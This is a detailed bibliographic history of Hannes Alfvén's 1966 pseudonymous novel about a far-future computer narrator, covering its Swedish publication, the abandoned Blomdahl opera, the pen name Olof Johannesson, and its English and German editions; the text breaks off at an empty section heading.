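# Publication history of Hannes Alfvén's Sagan om den stora datamaskinen and its translations

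## How the book was written and first published in Sweden

*Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* ("the tale of the big data machine") is a short 1966 Swedish novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén. It is written as a history of the world told by a computer in the far future. Albert Bonniers förlag (Bonniers) in Stockholm published the first edition under Alfvén's pen name, Olof Johannesson. English, German and Hungarian translations followed. The accounts of how Alfvén came to write the book date from about forty-five years or more later, and they disagree on some points.

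In 1966 Alfvén was fifty-eight and professor of plasma physics at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. A plasma is a gas whose particles carry electric charge. According to MacTutor's *Hannes Olof Gösta Alfvén*, a biography from the University of St Andrews, he had taught at KTH since 1940 and had held a personal chair in electronics since 1945, which was renamed plasma physics in 1963. His best-known discovery, from 1942, was a kind of wave that travels through a plasma by way of its magnetic field. Other physicists rejected the idea at first, but they now call these Alfvén waves. He won the Nobel Prize in 1970, four years after the book was published, and later descriptions of the book usually mention it.

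Swedes knew Alfvén outside physics too. Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer* (2011), an essay that the art site Rhizome credits to the artist Anna Lundh, is the fullest account of the book's origins. It says that by 1966 he was known for his work in the disarmament movement and for his criticism of Sweden's energy policy. That date is probably too early for the energy criticism. *When Computers Became Dangerous*, by the historian Ilshammar (2007), places his warnings about nuclear power a few years after the book, and the public quarrel that MacTutor records for 1967 was about money for his own research on peaceful fusion. Bonniers also published Alfvén under his own name. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Johannesson, Olof* lists *Världen-spegelvärlden*, a work on cosmology and antimatter that the firm published in the same year as the novel.

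In Lundh and Ilshammar's retelling, the novel's narrator starts with the formation of the Earth and treats biological evolution as a detour, necessary because minerals could not turn into computers without humans to build them. The first computers only calculate. Later ones run more and more of society, and people connect to them ever more closely, first through a combined telephone, radio and television called the Teletotal, then through a version worn on the wrist, and finally through a tiny unit that surgeons insert into a nerve channel. A political order named the "complete freedom democracy" promises to spare everyone the trouble of working and thinking. Then the whole network fails at once, worldwide. Nobody remembers how to supply food, water or electricity without it, and most people die. The survivors reconstruct their civilisation from archives and museums, and conclude that it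 is safest to keep people out of its most important functions. Computers learn to repair and copy themselves. By the narrator's time, they are working out whether to keep humans, either for nostalgic reasons or as a reserve in case of another disaster.

Readers disagree about what causes the breakdown and whether the narrator is a computer. Ilshammar, who gives page references to the first edition, calls the breakdown inexplicable. Lundh attributes it to a small human error, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction to human intervention. Lundh is also sure that the narrator turns out to be a computer, while the encyclopedia leaves open the possibility that it is a human.

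### From a child's tale to a history of the future

According to Lundh, someone else suggested that Alfvén write a story. His five-year-old grandson Gabriel, the son of the writer Inger Alfvén, was tired of Winnie the Pooh. A. A. Milne had written a book for his son Christopher Robin, and the suggestion was that Alfvén could write one for his grandson. Alfvén had an idea at once and set to work.

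Inger found the first draft useless. The subject suited adults better than children, and the dialogue was flat and full of science. In it, two male engineers discussed the future of society with a woman. Alfvén mentioned her red lips but not her profession. Inger told him what was wrong and suggested that he rethink the format and tell the story from another angle. She does not seem to have supplied the new angle herself. Alfvén remembered an old, failed German novel, which Lundh does not name, and took from it the idea of having someone describe the future by looking back on it.

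This helped because a historian needs no dialogue, so Alfvén could drop the characters who had given him so much trouble and write only exposition, which he was used to writing as a professor. Lundh reports that he then finished the book in a few summer months. She does not give the year, but it was most likely 1966, since the book was in the shops by late autumn that year.

KTH gives a shorter account in *About the opera*, a web page for a new opera based on the book. According to this page, the text began as a bedtime story for Alfvén's grandchildren and "gradually grew" into an observation about people, nature and technology. KTH's news article about the production, *Nobel laureate Alfvén’s visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* (2022), also says the book began as a bedtime story, as does a 2024 appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund for money towards a new English edition.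 The appeal's writer is a historian at KTH, apparently Johan Fredrikzon, whose KTH publication list includes a 2013 item under the book's title.

In both versions, a grandfather meant the story for a child. They differ on who had the idea, whether there was one grandchild or several, and how the text changed. The short version's phrase "gradually grew" suggests that the tale expanded beyond what Alfvén had planned as he went on with it. In Lundh's version, his first attempt failed, a professional told him why, and he dropped it and started again. Inger has a real part in the making of the book in Lundh's account but does not appear in the short version.

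KTH gives no source for its version, and Lundh does not say who told her about the first draft. All three bedtime-story texts come from people at the same institute, so they may well repeat one piece of local lore. The news article is also careless about Alfvén's life, placing his American post at Berkeley, while MacTutor places it in San Diego. Lundh's version is much the better of the two. She was investigating an abandoned opera on which Inger had worked, and she had seen the Alfvéns' draft libretto. Details like the red lips and the boredom with Winnie the Pooh sound like something Inger remembered. If so, the account is one participant's memory from more than forty years later, and it shows her in a rather good light. MacTutor supports it in one small respect, listing an Inger among Alfvén's five children and noting that one of his four daughters became a well-known author.

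### The 1966 edition

Bonniers published the book in Stockholm as a hardback. Lundh describes a cover with watercolour shades of yellow and green on a blue ground, circles that could be planets and a reel of magnetic tape, and lettering in a commercial script. After the main title, the cover read "en Vision av Olof Johannesson" (a vision by Olof Johannesson). Ilshammar also gives "en vision" as the subtitle in his list of references, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and the Manifund appeal give the Swedish title without it.

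The *Saga* of the title is still the everyday Swedish word for a fairy tale, so the title continued to suggest a children's story even after the contents had stopped being one. *Datamaskin*, literally "data machine", was then a normal word for a computer but now sounds obsolete. Gustaf Delin used it throughout *Om datamaskiner* ("On computers"), a magazine article from about the same time.

Lundh dates publication to the late autumn of 1966. She also writes that the composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl took part in a Stockholm festival of art and technology in September 1966 and read the book in hospital "a few weeks later", which suggests it was out by October or November. Neither Lundh, Ilshammar nor the encyclopedia gives the day of publication, the print run or the number of pages. Ilshammar cites pages up to 102, so the book had at least that many.

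Bonniers published Alfvén's book at a time when little science fiction was appearing in Sweden. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Sweden* reports that several publishers tried translated science fiction during the 1950s but found too few buyers. By 1960 only a very few foreign authors in the genre still appeared in Swedish, among them Ray Bradbury, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, and Swedish writers produced little science fiction in the decade that followed. The country's science fiction monthly, *Häpna!* ("Be Astounded!"), started in 1954 and closed in the spring of 1966, about half a year before Alfvén's book came out.

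Critics had little respect for science fiction. In 1954 the literary historian Elisabeth Tykesson had dismissed it as puerile power fantasy in *BLM*, the literary magazine that carried Bonniers' name, and her essay shaped academic opinion for years. But established Swedish authors had long written novels about oppressive future states, such as Karin Boye's *Kallocain* (1940), and critics accepted these as political or "warning" fiction without calling them science fiction. Harry Martinson's *Aniara* (1956), a verse epic about a spaceship that has lost its course, won high praise as poetry. According to Lundh, Alfvén had never written science fiction and had read Orwell and Huxley. His book, a sober mock history with no hero and no space battles, could pass as the more respectable kind of fiction.

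### Was it an instant success?

Lundh writes that it was, but she gives no sales figures and cites critics without names, newspapers or dates. In her paraphrase, one critic was struck by the author's command of science and history and by the impeccable logic. Another found the style "as impersonal as an annual report of a corporation", which may have been praise, since the narrator is supposed to be a computer. Lundh does not say whether this second critic was Swedish, and the remark could as easily come from an American review of the translation. The Manifund appeal mentions much speculation about the author in the national newspapers, but it cites no issue either. These accounts are weak evidence of what Swedish reviewers thought of the book itself.

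The firmest dates come from the opera house. Blomdahl had turned *Aniara* into a very successful opera in 1959. After he left hospital he wrote to Alfvén that the book had "ignited" him and that he wanted to put it on the stage. Alfvén was doubtful, but agreed on condition that he and Inger write the libretto together. On 10 May 1967 Blomdahl set out his plans in a letter to Göran Gentele, director of the Royal Opera in Stockholm. Two days later Gentele's secretary typed a memo, marked "top secret", that listed the work as commissioned for the 1969–70 season. The two men presented the project to the press on 14 September 1967, in Alfvén's own department at KTH, and the daily *Dagens Nyheter* covered it with enthusiasm. Blomdahl died the next summer before he had begun to compose, and the opera died with him. (Lundh's date for his death, Friday 14 July 1968, cannot be right as it stands, because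 that day was a Sunday. 14 June was a Friday. Her other dates deserve a second source where one exists.)

A commission from the national opera within about half a year is remarkable for a first novel, but it is evidence of the book's standing rather than its sales. One influential composer loved the book, and by then newspapers could write about a famous professor and a computer opera as well as the text. The London publisher of the 1968 translation also advertised the book's Swedish success on the jacket flap, but it had a commercial interest in doing so. Bonniers followed the hardback with a paperback in 1969, which suggests that the book continued to find readers. "Instant success" is therefore fair if it means that people in Stockholm's cultural life noticed the book quickly, but it is unknown whether many Swedes bought it in its first season.

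The book's political effect is easier to judge, though two historians give different accounts of it. The Manifund appeal credits the book with stirring up debate among politicians and intellectuals about the future of computing, until worries about data and privacy took over in the early 1970s. Ilshammar calls the book a dark satire somewhat ahead of its time, and puts the start of Sweden's great debate on the risks of computers almost four years later. He examined the private members' bills, interpellations and questions about computers in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, from 1960 to 1973. Activity rose clearly from 1968 onwards, and the tone abruptly became critical between 1969 and 1970. If Alfvén's book influenced politicians in 1966 or 1967, they did not respond with proposals. However, Ilshammar's newspaper sample covers only October 1970, so his study cannot rule out a lively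 press debate when the book was new.

The mood of the time makes his view more likely. In the mid-1960s most Swedish politicians saw computers as a sensible way to run a growing welfare state. Delin's worry in his article was American dominance of the computer industry, and he proposed reserving part of the state's purchases for Swedish manufacturers such as SAAB. Readers could also interpret the book in different ways. Ilshammar thinks its moral is obvious, that people should not become the slaves of large and vulnerable systems, whereas Lundh finds no clear position in it for or against technology. The public argument that broke out over the census forms of October 1970 was mainly about what the authorities might do with people's personal data. The danger Alfvén had described, of a society that starves when its computers stop, got much less attention.

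## The pen name: how Alfvén was identified and why he used it

Swedish critics suspected at once that Olof Johannesson was a pen name. According to Lundh's Triple Canopy essay, the critic who admired the book's logic thought that its author must have come out of a computer laboratory. This was presumably a joke, though a fitting one, because the book's narrator is probably a machine. The Manifund appeal mentions speculation in the newspapers, but neither it nor Lundh's essay records any of the wrong guesses.

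Lundh writes that after only a few weeks of guessing, it came out that Johannesson was Hannes Alfvén. This was probably around December 1966. Lundh does not give the date or the newspaper that first named him, and neither does the Manifund appeal or Ilshammar, who only explains who was behind the pseudonym. The Stockholm dailies from November 1966 to January 1967 are the obvious place to look.

The Royal Opera's "top secret" memo of 12 May 1967 is the earliest dated document Lundh describes that connects Alfvén with the title. It lists "professor Hannes Alfvén" as librettist of the planned opera, but not as author of the book. When the composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl first wrote to Alfvén about the book, he either already knew that Johannesson was Alfvén or addressed the letter to the pen name and Bonniers forwarded it. Lundh gives no date for the letter, so it can't be used to date Alfvén's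 identification as the author.

Lundh reports a rumour that Bonniers had leaked the name to get people talking about the novel, but does not say who spread the rumour. The firm could have done it, since a well-known professor made a better story than an unknown Johannesson, and Bonniers also had Alfvén's cosmology book to sell that year. But other people could have let the name slip too. His daughter Inger had criticised the first draft, and colleagues at KTH may have recognised his opinions.

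Alfvén does not seem to have guarded the secret very closely. He gave a copy of the Swedish edition to Billy Klüver, a former student who had become an engineer at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. His dedication in it thanked Klüver for his thesis project, a 1954 animated film about the motion of electrons. Lundh saw the copy at the home of Klüver's widow in 2009 and remarks that Alfvén still remembered the film twelve years later, which would date the gift to 1966. If so, Alfvén was giving the book away as his own at about the time when journalists were guessing who had written it. But Lundh quotes no date from the dedication, and Alfvén may have written it after they had found out.

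### How the news spread

By the following autumn, Alfvén was appearing in public as the book's author. Blomdahl had insisted on holding the press conference of 14 September 1967 in Alfvén's department at KTH. The two men had no music or scenes to present. They talked about how computers would relieve people of chores and eventually of thinking, and Blomdahl said he would gladly let a supercomputer replace him.

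*Dagens Nyheter* headlined its article, in Lundh's translation, "Secret Book of Atomic Professor Makes the Opera Dust Swirl". If Lundh is right about the few weeks, the book had stopped being a secret most of a year earlier. In another article, Göran Gentele, the director of the Royal Opera, announced that the Metropolitan Opera in New York had invited the work for its American premiere. KTH's 2022 article on the later opera also mentions plans for both houses.

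The news reached American readers before they could buy the book in English. Werner Wiskari, a correspondent for the *New York Times*, reported on the opera in the article "Swede Is Writing Man's Last Song". Blomdahl told him that electronic sounds and recordings of real noises would make up 50 to 60 per cent of the music. Heartbeats from cardiac patients, including Blomdahl's own, would illustrate stress. There would be no arias, and a large choir would sing words and phrases from science and technology. According to Lundh, Wiskari wrote about Blomdahl and Alfvén as if they were household names. She gives no date for the article, but it probably followed soon after the press conference.

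A second American notice, *Satirical Physicist Turns Librettist*, appeared in the 11 November 1967 issue of Science News. The headline only makes sense if the editors knew that the physicist, almost certainly Alfvén, had written a satire.

Blomdahl spent the following months planning and collecting material instead of composing, partly because the electronic studio he wanted to use was still being built. In the summer of 1968 he telephoned Alfvén to say that he was ready to start writing the music. He died of a heart attack that evening. Lundh mistakenly gives the month as July. Two other sources date Blomdahl's death to 14 June 1968: Gehrmans' *Karl-Birger Blomdahl*, a short biography from a Swedish music publisher, and BnF's *Karl-Birger Blomdahl (1916-1968)*, the French national library's record for the composer.

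The month of Blomdahl's death matters because Lundh uses it to date an episode at the *New York Times*. She writes that "only three months before", Wiskari had reprimanded Harvey Gardner, who reviewed the novel for the newspaper, for not knowing Johannesson's real identity. If she counted from June, when Blomdahl died, Wiskari's letter dates from about March 1968. If she counted from July, the month she mistakenly gives, it dates from about April. But the weekday she gives, Friday, is correct for the June date, which suggests that she knew the right date and wrote down the wrong month. Gardner's review must have appeared before the letter, presumably not long before.

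Gardner had missed an article that his own newspaper had very probably printed a few months earlier, written by the man who now corrected him. He was probably reviewing the American edition. Its jacket may not have given Alfvén's name, or Gardner may not have read it. His mistake shows that a press conference in Stockholm and a report in a major American newspaper had not made the name common knowledge among people who wrote about books in the United States. One reviewer in New York is not evidence that the secret had held in Sweden.

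Wiskari's letter mentioned the opera, and Lundh thinks this is probably why the *New York Times* obituary of Blomdahl listed "The Saga of the Super Computer" as his unfinished "second space opera". Swedish obituaries left the project out, she thinks, because the announcement was old news by then and nothing had happened since.

Victor Gollancz, the London publisher of the 1968 British edition, used Alfvén's identification to promote the book. On the jacket flap, Gollancz wrote that Professor Alfvén "has lost his anonymity completely" because the book had been so successful in Sweden. Gollancz also announced a forthcoming opera there, so the publisher must have prepared the text before Blomdahl died, or at least before hearing of his death. The claim about Alfvén's anonymity concerned Sweden, so it does not really conflict with Gardner's ignorance.

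The Gollancz flap attributes the author's exposure to the book's success, whereas the rumour is that Bonniers exposed him to bring about that success. Lundh's timing makes the flap's version hard to accept as it stands, because a few weeks is very little time for a book's popularity to expose its author. Sales and publicity may well have helped each other after that. The flap's word "completely" is also advertising language, though nothing in the Swedish evidence after September 1967 contradicts it.

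Librarians may have been better informed than Gardner. Open Library's record for the 1968 American edition includes the Library of Congress shelf number PZ4.A387. The letter after the point in such numbers normally stands for the author's surname, so the A suggests that the library filed the novel under Alfvén rather than Johannesson. This is an inference from one number, and the library could have assigned or changed it later.

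The pen name stayed in use. The Computer History Museum's catalogue record for the 1969 American paperback, *The end of man?*, still lists the author as Olof Johannesson. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also keeps its entry under that name and explains in the first line who Johannesson was.

### Why he used another name

Of these accounts, only Lundh's offers a reason for the pen name. She writes that Alfvén disliked how carelessly authors such as Orwell and Huxley moved between science and science fiction, because readers then had trouble telling them apart. He kept the novel separate from his scientific writings by letting Johannesson tell the story.

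This explanation is sensible, but Lundh does not quote Alfvén or say where she learned it. She may have heard it from Inger, or found it in a letter or an old interview. She also describes only what the pen name achieved, and leaves the reader to conclude that Alfvén chose it for that purpose. She could have taken his opinion of Orwell and Huxley and his reason for using a pen name from separate sources and connected them herself.

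No statement by Alfvén about why he used the pen name has turned up. The most likely source is the afterword he wrote for a later Swedish edition. Osqledaren's *The nuclear reactor that turned into an opera stage* (2023), an article about the KTH production, mentions only the afterword's comments on Blomdahl's opera. His papers in California may also contain an explanation. UC San Diego Library's *Hannes Alfvén Papers, 1945-1991*, the guide to the thirty boxes, describes nearly all his works in some form, many in draft, and lists a 1988 text called "Memoirs of a Dissident Scientist". But the collection mainly covers his years in San Diego, which began after the novel came out, and according to the guide it holds little about his personal life.

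Without an explanation from Alfvén himself, the best evidence for why he used a pen name is how he signed his other writing. He signed his 1966 cosmology book, *Världen-spegelvärlden*, as H. Alfvén. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, an English translation came out the same year, also under his own name. So he was willing to write for the general public and to put his name to bold ideas.

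The two books together fit Lundh's explanation well. In one, Alfvén asked readers to take a speculative theory seriously as science. The other was an invented history, but it too started with the formation of the Earth, and he had been publishing research on the origin of the solar system since the 1940s. If both books had carried the same name, readers could reasonably have wondered how much of the novel he meant as a forecast or how much of the cosmology was fiction. MacTutor also describes how other scientists had resisted his theories for years, so he had some reason not to give them a novel to joke about. All of this is inference, because the title pages show that he used different names for the two books but don't explain why.

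Alfvén probably took the pen name Olof Johannesson from his own middle name and his father's first name. His full name was Hannes Olof Gösta Alfvén, and MacTutor gives his father's name as Johannes. "Johannesson" means "son of Johannes", so the pen name describes him accurately under the old Swedish custom of forming a surname from the father's first name. Hannes is also a short form of Johannes. No source says that Alfvén put the name together in this way. Olof and Johannesson are both ordinary Swedish names, so the match could be a coincidence, but it would be surprising for both halves to fit by chance.

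If he did it on purpose, he was probably not trying very hard to stay hidden, since someone who wants lasting secrecy does not usually build a false name out of his own middle name and his father's first name. But a thin disguise was enough to keep a novel off a scientist's list of publications, even after everyone knew who Johannesson was. That may be why Alfvén seems to have been so relaxed about appearing at the press conference. He may also just have enjoyed making a puzzle of his name.

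Alfvén may also have used the pen name because the book is presented as a history written in the far future, which a Stockholm professor of 1966 could not have written. Lundh comes close to stating this reason. The original cover presented the book as a vision "av Olof Johannesson", and in the draft libretto that Alfvén and Inger later wrote, "Olof Johannesson" heads the column for the computer-voiced narrator. Blomdahl wanted a synthetic voice for the part, and the speech laboratory at KTH took on the job of making it. Johannesson had thus become a character in the opera. The Alfvéns wrote the draft after Alfvén had been identified as the author, so they may simply have reused the name once it no longer hid his identity. But if Alfvén thought of Johannesson as the narrator from the beginning, the name was part of the fiction as well as a way to conceal who wrote it.

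A political motive is also possible, but none of the sources proposes one, and Alfvén's conduct soon afterwards counts against it. Lundh finds a distrust of politicians and bureaucrats in the book, and Alfvén, who depended on the Swedish state for research money, might have preferred not to sign a satire about how officials run society. But in 1967, during his dispute over funding for fusion research, he said, "My work is no longer desired in this country," which does not suggest that he was afraid to annoy the government.

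Lundh's explanation remains the most likely, though it rests on her word. The cosmology book supports it, and neither the playful name nor the narrator's role in the story conflicts with it.

Whatever his reason for using a pen name, Alfvén was not yet a Nobel laureate when he wrote the book. Later descriptions can obscure this. On its page about the opera, for example, KTH describes the book as "written in 1966 by KTH Professor and Nobel Laureate Hannes Alfvén". The same page gives 1970 as the year of the prize, so the wording is shorthand rather than an error. Ilshammar more carefully calls him a "later winner".

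In 1966 Alfvén had a professor's reputation to consider, and it was mixed. Other physicists had come to accept his waves, but his cosmology was controversial. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that his 1970 Nobel Prize in Physics, shared with Louis Néel, may have surprised some of his more conventional colleagues, who had long thought of him as a maverick. He could not have been protecting a laureate's standing in 1966, and to say that he was protecting his chances of a prize would be hindsight. By the time he won, Swedish newspaper readers had known for almost four years that he was Olof Johannesson.

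## The English editions of 1968 and 1969

Three publishers sold Naomi Walford's English translation under three titles. Victor Gollancz in London published it as *The Great Computer: A Vision* (1968), and Coward-McCann in New York as *The Tale of the Big Computer: A Vision* (1968). Award Books, also of New York, issued a cheap paperback in 1969 as *The End of Man?* Walford was best known for her English version of Mika Waltari's historical novel *The Egyptian*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits her with the translation and lists the American titles as variants of the British one. A Malaysian university catalogue entry, UiTM Library's *The great computer a vision*, also credits her for the Gollancz edition, with her first name misspelled "Noami".

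The lengths in the table below come from library and museum records. Open Library's *The great computer* (2008) covers the London hardback, another Open Library record covers the New York hardback, and a Computer History Museum record covers the paperback. Texas A&M University has both the Coward-McCann edition and the Award paperback. None of these records includes a price, so the prices come from a database of science fiction editions, in Author Wars' *The Great Computer* and the database's entries for the American hardback and the paperback. The database credits the American hardback's price to "Tuck", presumably the bibliographer Donald Tuck.

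| Title | Publisher | Length | Price | Author's name in catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Computer: A Vision* | Victor Gollancz, London, 1968 (hardback) | 126 pages | 21 shillings | Alfvén at Open Library, Johannesson at UiTM Library |
| *The Tale of the Big Computer: A Vision* | Coward-McCann, New York, 1968 (hardback) | 126 pages | $4.00 | Johannesson at Texas A&M |
| *The End of Man?* | Award Books, New York, 1969 (paperback) | 128 pages | $0.60 | Johannesson at the Computer History Museum, Alfvén at Texas A&M |

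The two hardbacks have the same number of pages, so one publisher may have printed from the other's typesetting. The spelling could show which publisher set the type. The English text that a reader posted on the Russian site Proza.ru in 2024, apparently from the Award paperback, has American spellings such as "labor" and "colored". If the Gollancz edition has them too, Gollancz probably used Coward-McCann's typesetting.

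The paperback clearly derives from the American hardback. The Computer History Museum notes that the book first appeared as *The Tale of the Big Computer*, and gives the paperback the same Library of Congress number as the Coward-McCann edition. Texas A&M also names Tandem Books of London as a publisher, so the paperback may have been on sale in Britain too.

### The titles

The American title, *The Tale of the Big Computer*, is almost a word-for-word translation of the Swedish. *Stora* can mean "big" or "great", so Gollancz's "great" is just as correct, though it makes the machine sound grander. Gollancz also dropped the word "tale", which weakens a joke. The Swedish and American titles lead readers to expect a fairy tale, and Walford's translation ends like one, with "We shall all live happily ever after", while the supercomputers are still calculating how many people to keep, if any.

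Both 1968 publishers kept the Swedish cover's "A Vision". Neither put "data machine" in the title, but Walford often uses the phrase in the text to mean a computer.

Award's title is unrelated to the Swedish one, but it suits the last chapter, where the narrator asks whether computers will abolish mankind and answers that nobody expects people to disappear altogether. Humans kept some horses after the engine made them unnecessary, and the narrator expects computers to show at least as much consideration.

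The main text of the author entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction wrongly calls the London edition "The Big Computer", while the list of works below it correctly gives "The Great Computer". Both library records for the Gollancz edition use "Great", as does Lundh's Triple Canopy essay, which describes a copy.

The other mistake is to date the English text to 1966, the year of the Swedish original. Open Library and Texas A&M both date the first American edition to 1968. Aberystwyth University's chronology of computers in fiction lists *The Tale of the Big Computer* under 1966, and Rhizome gives the same date after a passage from Walford's translation. Some online reference pages date the American edition two years before the British one.

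### Which 1968 edition came first

The earliest datable evidence is American. Gardner's *New York Times* review, probably of the Coward-McCann edition, had appeared by about March 1968. A second reviewer used the American title in a magazine dated June 1968. The best clue to the date of the London edition is its jacket flap, which predates the news of Blomdahl's death in June, but Gollancz could have published the book some time before or after that news.

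Bibliographers disagree on the order of the English editions. In its author entry, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts Gollancz first and treats the American title as the variant, but its survey of computers in fiction does the opposite. Author Wars also treats the American title as the variant. None of them gives a month for either edition, so they may just have had to choose one title as the main one. The library records say "1st American ed.", but this doesn't show which English edition came first, because an American publisher could use that phrase for any book already published abroad, and this one had appeared in Sweden.

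Library of Congress numbers are of limited use in dating the English editions. The American edition's number begins with 68, for 1968. The Gollancz number begins with 77 because it comes from a series, used around 1970, in which every number began with 7, so the 77 does not stand for 1977. All that can probably be inferred from it is that a British copy reached Washington late.

The order of publication is therefore still uncertain. The American edition may well have come first, but a dated British review or a notice in the London book trade press could easily show otherwise.

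### Alfvén or Johannesson in the catalogues

Texas A&M lists the Coward-McCann hardback under "Johannesson, Olof" and the Award paperback under "Alfvén, Hannes, 1908-1995". The second heading includes the year of Alfvén's death, so somebody wrote or revised it in 1995 or later. The university keeps the hardback in remote storage and the paperback in a special science fiction collection, so different people may well have catalogued them, years apart. The different headings therefore don't show that librarians learned who the author was between 1968 and 1969.

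A heading under Johannesson doesn't prove ignorance either. Cataloguers can file a book under the name on its title page even when they know the author's real name. UiTM Library lists the Gollancz edition under Johannesson, although Gollancz named Alfvén on the jacket. (Libraries often throw jackets away, so the cataloguer may never have seen it.)

The shelf numbers are slightly better evidence, because changing one means relabelling the book. Texas A&M's number for the hardback is PZ4.J6417, where the J evidently stands for Johannesson. Open Library gives PZ4.A387 for the same edition, apparently with an A for Alfvén. American libraries commonly copied their numbers from the Library of Congress, so J6417 could be the Library of Congress's original number and A387 its later correction. Alternatively, Texas A&M may have devised J6417 itself.

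This weakens the case that librarians in Washington knew more than Gardner did in 1968. The printed volumes of the *National Union Catalog*, which reproduced the Library of Congress's cards, could settle the question because they are dated and nobody can revise them.

### The battle on Award's back cover

Award sold the paperback as a thriller. Schlock Value's blog review, *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)*, reproduces the whole back cover. The copywriter asked whether the breakdown was human error or a plot by the computers, then announced a "nightmare battle" between the few surviving humans and the Big Computer.

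The book has no such battle. When the network fails, the power goes out and the computers begin to rust. People smash some for parts but carefully preserve most. The survivors set up schools to learn how the machines work, and eventually get them running again. In the last chapter, the narrator considers a human revolt but dismisses it as foolish, because computers control all production and communication, and people think too slowly to do more than local damage and are deeply grateful to the computers anyway.

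The copywriter was right that nobody knows what caused the breakdown. The narrator reports two technical theories. In one, a central computer sends a faulty signal that cuts off its own power, so it can't send a correction. In the other, the central computers respond to a small fault by diverting other machines to work on it, mistakenly including the ones that run the electricity supply. The narrator considers neither theory certain, and neither involves a plot.

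Later, though, the narrator attributes the "bureaucratic disaster" to the human lust for power and moral failings. The text therefore supports both accounts of the cause, since Ilshammar's "inexplicable" matches the earlier chapters and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's "human intervention" matches the later remark.

In Walford's text, the narrator never claims to be a computer, but mentions that it had become hard to tell whether a person or a computer had written a work of history. Alfvén may have meant this as a joke about the book itself.

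Schlock Value's blogger thought that Award had described "an entirely different book". By the blogger's count, the disaster takes up perhaps ten of the paperback's roughly 120 pages. The blogger loved the front cover, which shows a figure in green and pink lounging under a green witch's hat, but thought it equally unrelated to the contents. Award presumably thought that people who bought 60-cent science fiction paperbacks wanted to read about a fight.

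### Reviews and an excerpt

The second American reviewer of 1968 was Judith Merril, a science fiction writer and anthologist who reviewed books for *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. Author Wars lists her review of *The Tale of the Big Computer* in the June issue. The magazine's index, *Stories (by date)*, gives the theme of that month's column as political and social criticism in science fiction. It names four other books and adds "1 more", which must be Alfvén's if both listings are complete.

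One of the four was *The Report from Iron Mountain*, a satire written as a secret official study of whether the United States could afford peace. It was a good companion for Alfvén's mock history, since both books present alarming conclusions in the flat tone of an official document. Merril evidently read Alfvén as a social critic.

She can't have written about him at great length. The column ran from page 47 to page 53, according to FantLab's *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, June 1968*, which leaves an average of less than a page and a half for each of five books. None of these listings gives her verdict. It would be in the magazine itself, and the column may also be reprinted in *The Merril Theory of Lit'ry Criticism* (Aqueduct Press), which includes 38 of her columns from 1965 to 1969, according to Harris's *Judith Merril's Take On Classic Science Fiction*.

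Schlock Value's much later review is mixed. The blogger found the book dry and was glad it was short, but admired how well Alfvén had foreseen remote work, online shopping and smartphones. The blogger thought the funniest part was the computers' version of democracy, in which citizens vote from home on a numbered list of proposals with the best one at the top, and soon write programs that choose number one for them.

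The blogger was less sure about the calendar, which labels years before the first computer B.C. ("Before Computer") and later years A.D. ("After Data"). Walford must have written at least the "B.C." half of the joke, because Swedes don't use that abbreviation for years before Christ.

In 1977, Abbe Mowshowitz included an excerpt from the translation in *Inside Information: Computers in Fiction*, an anthology from the textbook publisher Addison-Wesley. Author Wars' *Inside Information* lists the anthology as a paperback of 345 pages plus a preface, priced at $7.95. The excerpt, published seven years after Alfvén won the Nobel Prize, has the American hardback's title, and Author Wars' *The Tale of the Big Computer (excerpt)* credits it to Olof Johannesson. Mowshowitz also gave the Computer History Museum its copy of the Award paperback.

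### Reading the book in English now

Nobody seems to have reprinted the complete translation since 1969. The entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, last updated in 2022, lists no English edition after Award's. In 2024 a historian at KTH was still asking for money to produce a new one.

Readers can look for a second-hand copy or go to a library, though Texas A&M does not lend its paperback. Open Library offers an online preview of the Coward-McCann edition, which the Internet Archive has scanned. The text on Proza.ru is easier to search, and the person who posted it gives the address of a separate Internet Archive upload, titled *The Tale of the Big Computer*. Alfvén died in 1995, so the book is still in copyright in Europe, and these online copies could disappear. The Coward-McCann scan is better for quoting, because the Proza.ru text is full of scanning errors, such as "the human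 bruin" for "the human brain".

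## Other languages and later editions

The book also appeared in German and Hungarian, and perhaps in other languages. Much is known about the German edition, but only the title and subtitle of the Hungarian one have been found.

### The German edition of 1970

Limes-Verlag in Wiesbaden published a 112-page German edition, *Saga vom grossen Computer. Ein Rückblick aus der Zukunft* ("Saga of the big computer: a look back from the future"), in 1970. These details come from Meyer-Spasche's *Some Remarks on the Impact of Computers on Mathematics and Physics* (2019). She thanks Wikipedia and Google for helping her find references and gives this book as one example, so she may have taken the details from a website rather than the title page.

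She names no translator. Her reference list has a single entry for the Swedish, British and German editions, under "Johannesson, Olof alias Alfvén, Hannes", so it doesn't show whose name Limes printed. It was probably Johannesson's. The entry *Alfvén, Hannes* in the GND, a file of names shared by German-speaking libraries, lists Johannesson as Alfvén's pseudonym. It also has a general note that more of his titles may be under the pseudonym, but the note doesn't mention any particular book.

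The German word *Saga* is a false friend of the Swedish *saga*. It means an old Icelandic chronicle or a long family novel, while a fairy tale is a *Märchen*. The German title therefore loses the hint of a bedtime story, though it suits a mock history well. Limes also replaced "a vision" with a subtitle that reveals the narrator's position in time.

Neither English hardback had "saga" in its title, so whoever chose the German one probably knew the Swedish title. That is only a slight reason to think that the translator worked from Swedish, because publishers often print a translated book's original title on the copyright page. (Anyone looking for a copy should try *großen* as well as *grossen*. Meyer-Spasche sometimes writes "ss" where standard German has "ß".)

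Alfvén won his Nobel Prize in the same year. The physics prize is announced in October and a translation takes months, so Limes had very probably decided on the book before he won. In his Nobel lecture, Alfvén spoke about how new instruments change the course of science, but Meyer-Spasche points out that he did not mention computers. She thinks he probably wrote the book to make people ask whether they should automate everything they can. He could also have wanted to amuse a grandchild.

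### Brunnstein's article in *Die Zeit*

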